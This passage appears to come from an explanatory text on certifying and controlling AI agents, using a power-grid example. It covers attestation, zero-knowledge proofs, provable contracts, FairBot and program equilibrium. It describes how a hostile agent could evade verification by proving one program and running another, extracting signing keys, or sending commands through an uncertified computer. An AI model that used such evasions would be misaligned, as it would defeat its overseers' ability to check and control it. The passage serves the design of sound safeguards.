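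How much correlation a study finds depends partly on how the analyst defines independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the apparent excess of agreement can virtually disappear under a different definition. This doesn't affect the bound of 1/6, which doesn't depend on any measure of correlation.

### Certificates from an opponent

An opponent can send a valid proof about one program and run another. In the 2026 thesis for ARIA's program, Ammann says more generally that outsiders need good reason to trust that a proof is about the actual system, and expects existing techniques to need further work before they can provide that reason.

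*Attestation* addresses this problem with hardware. A chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The operator sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that the opponent can't reuse an old one. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the one in the certificate, the chip has loaded the certified program. The opponent may still replace the program afterward, so the operator has to repeat the check or use a chip that locks the program in place. Someone who owns the chip also has time to attack it, and an opponent who extracts the secret key can sign any report.

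An opponent may also refuse to reveal its program. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a battery's owner could publish a hash of its software and prove that the software with this hash never orders a swing above 10 MW, while keeping the code secret. The owner still has to find an ordinary proof first, because the technique only hides a proof. Many compact zero-knowledge proofs are convincing only if the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems, so the verifier has to add the chance of a forgery to the bound. Some rely on elliptic curves, which were among the methods in doubt after Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement in December.

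Neither a copy of an opponent nor a proof about it shows what else the opponent owns. A certificate for one battery system doesn't rule out a second, uncertified computer that can send commands to the same battery. To rely on a proof about the opponent's conduct, the operator needs a connection that accepts commands only from the certified system.

If the operator has that control, it can check individual actions instead of whole policies. In a *provable contract*, proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro, the parties write their rules in a formal language such as Lean. An AI system that wants to act submits the action with a proof that it obeys the rules, and the contract carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The checker can be very small. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro cites a 708-line program that checks proofs in the language Metamath. This works even if the other system is hostile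 and far more capable than the checker, as long as the checker and its hardware are sound.

On the grid, the rule could be that approved swings never exceed 100 MW in total. Any five batteries could then swing by 20 MW, and the contract would reject a sixth. This is more flexible than fixed caps of 10 MW, which limit every battery to half its power even when the others are idle. But the contract needs a reliable record of the swings it has approved. If two copies of the checker each read a total of 80 MW and approve another 20 MW at the same moment, the total reaches 120 MW.

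### Programs that read each other's code

Exchanging proofs can also change the other party's incentives. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a different one, because the other program would then defect. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure on its own.

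Self-predicting agents may also cooperate with their copies, but they infer that the other agent resembles them instead of reading its code. Comparing code is reliable but brittle, because one extra space in a comment makes the two programs' texts differ, and both programs then defect.

In 2014, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proposed a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots, possibly written by different people, seem to face the same circle as the programs that copy each other's numbers, since each waits for evidence about the other. Surprisingly, they cooperate. Write $A$ for "the first cooperates", $B$ for "the second cooperates", and $\Box X$ for "there is a proof of $X$". By construction,

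$$A\leftrightarrow\Box B,\qquad B\leftrightarrow\Box A.$$

Let $P$ be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of $P$, there are proofs of $A$ and of $B$, so both programs cooperate and $P$ is true. The programs can carry out this reasoning, so they can prove $\Box P\rightarrow P$. By Löb's theorem (1955), they can then also prove $P$, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates. A FairBot can act on a proof about what the other will do, but the number-copying programs stay at 0 because each reacts only to what the other has already done.

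FairBot as described searches through infinitely many possible proofs. The mathematician Andrew Critch (2019) analyzed versions that only search proofs up to a certain length. He proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem and showed that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough. If a limit is too small, the search fails and both defect. In the same year, Caspar Oesterheld published a design that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs simulate each other in turn, but each level has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain, so they finish after about $1/\varepsilon$ levels on average and cooperate.

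All of these results are fragile in practice because the programs have to read each other's true code and use compatible proof systems. Meulemans and colleagues object that most such work assumes full transparency. Even the full weights of a large neural network would not help much, because nobody knows how to find a short proof of what the network will do.

For a safety guarantee, however, FairBot is useful because it refuses to cooperate without a proof. In an earlier example, the controller could keep its reserve for a payoff of 1 or sell it for 3, but a sale led to a blackout and a loss of 100 if another company's battery system then swung. A cautious controller sells only if it has a proof that the battery system won't swing. If it can't find one, it keeps the reserve, so fragility reduces its profit but doesn't cause a blackout.

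The guarantee depends on how reliably the proof applies to the program that is actually running. Suppose the controller pays the battery's owner 1 unit for a certificate, and the certificate is false with probability $\varepsilon$. The controller's expected payoff from selling is then $2(1-\varepsilon)-101\varepsilon$, which exceeds the safe payoff of 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/103, or about 1%.

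### What a party gains by refusing

The battery's owner can also choose whether to certify its system. The system earns 2 by staying quiet and 5 by swinging after a sale, so with the payment a certified system earns 3. If the controller never sells without a certificate, an owner who refuses to certify gets at most 2. But if the controller sells anyway with probability $s$, an uncertified system that always swings earns $5s+(1-s)=1+4s$ on average. This exceeds 3 when $s$ is above 1/2, so leniency can make refusal profitable. It also lets an uncertified system cause a blackout with probability $s$.

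On a shared grid, a battery owner can gain by refusing to provide a certificate, even if the operator is careful. Suppose the verifier assumes that any battery without a certificate could swing by its full 20 MW. Each such battery then has the same effect as a bypassed cap, so four of them leave the other six with only 3.3 MW each. The owners who refuse keep all of their power, while those who cooperate have theirs cut to make room. Each owner is then better off refusing, and if six do, no limit on the other four can prevent a blackout.

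Some owners have better reasons to refuse. A certificate might reveal trade secrets, and access to a system's code or weights would help an attacker train against it, as researchers did with KataGo. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this problem. Other owners may be willing to certify their systems but unable to, as is normal for large AI models today. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of hostile intent, but the verifier still has to assume the worst about the system's behavior.

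The operator can remove the advantage of refusing certification, for example by giving every uncertified battery a hardware cap of 5 MW and sharing the rest of the reserve among the certified ones. With four uncertified batteries, the other six could then have 13.3 MW each, so certifying would give an owner more power instead of less. This works for any agent that needs the operator's connection, including an opponent's agent. An agent that can reach the grid some other way doesn't have this incentive to certify.
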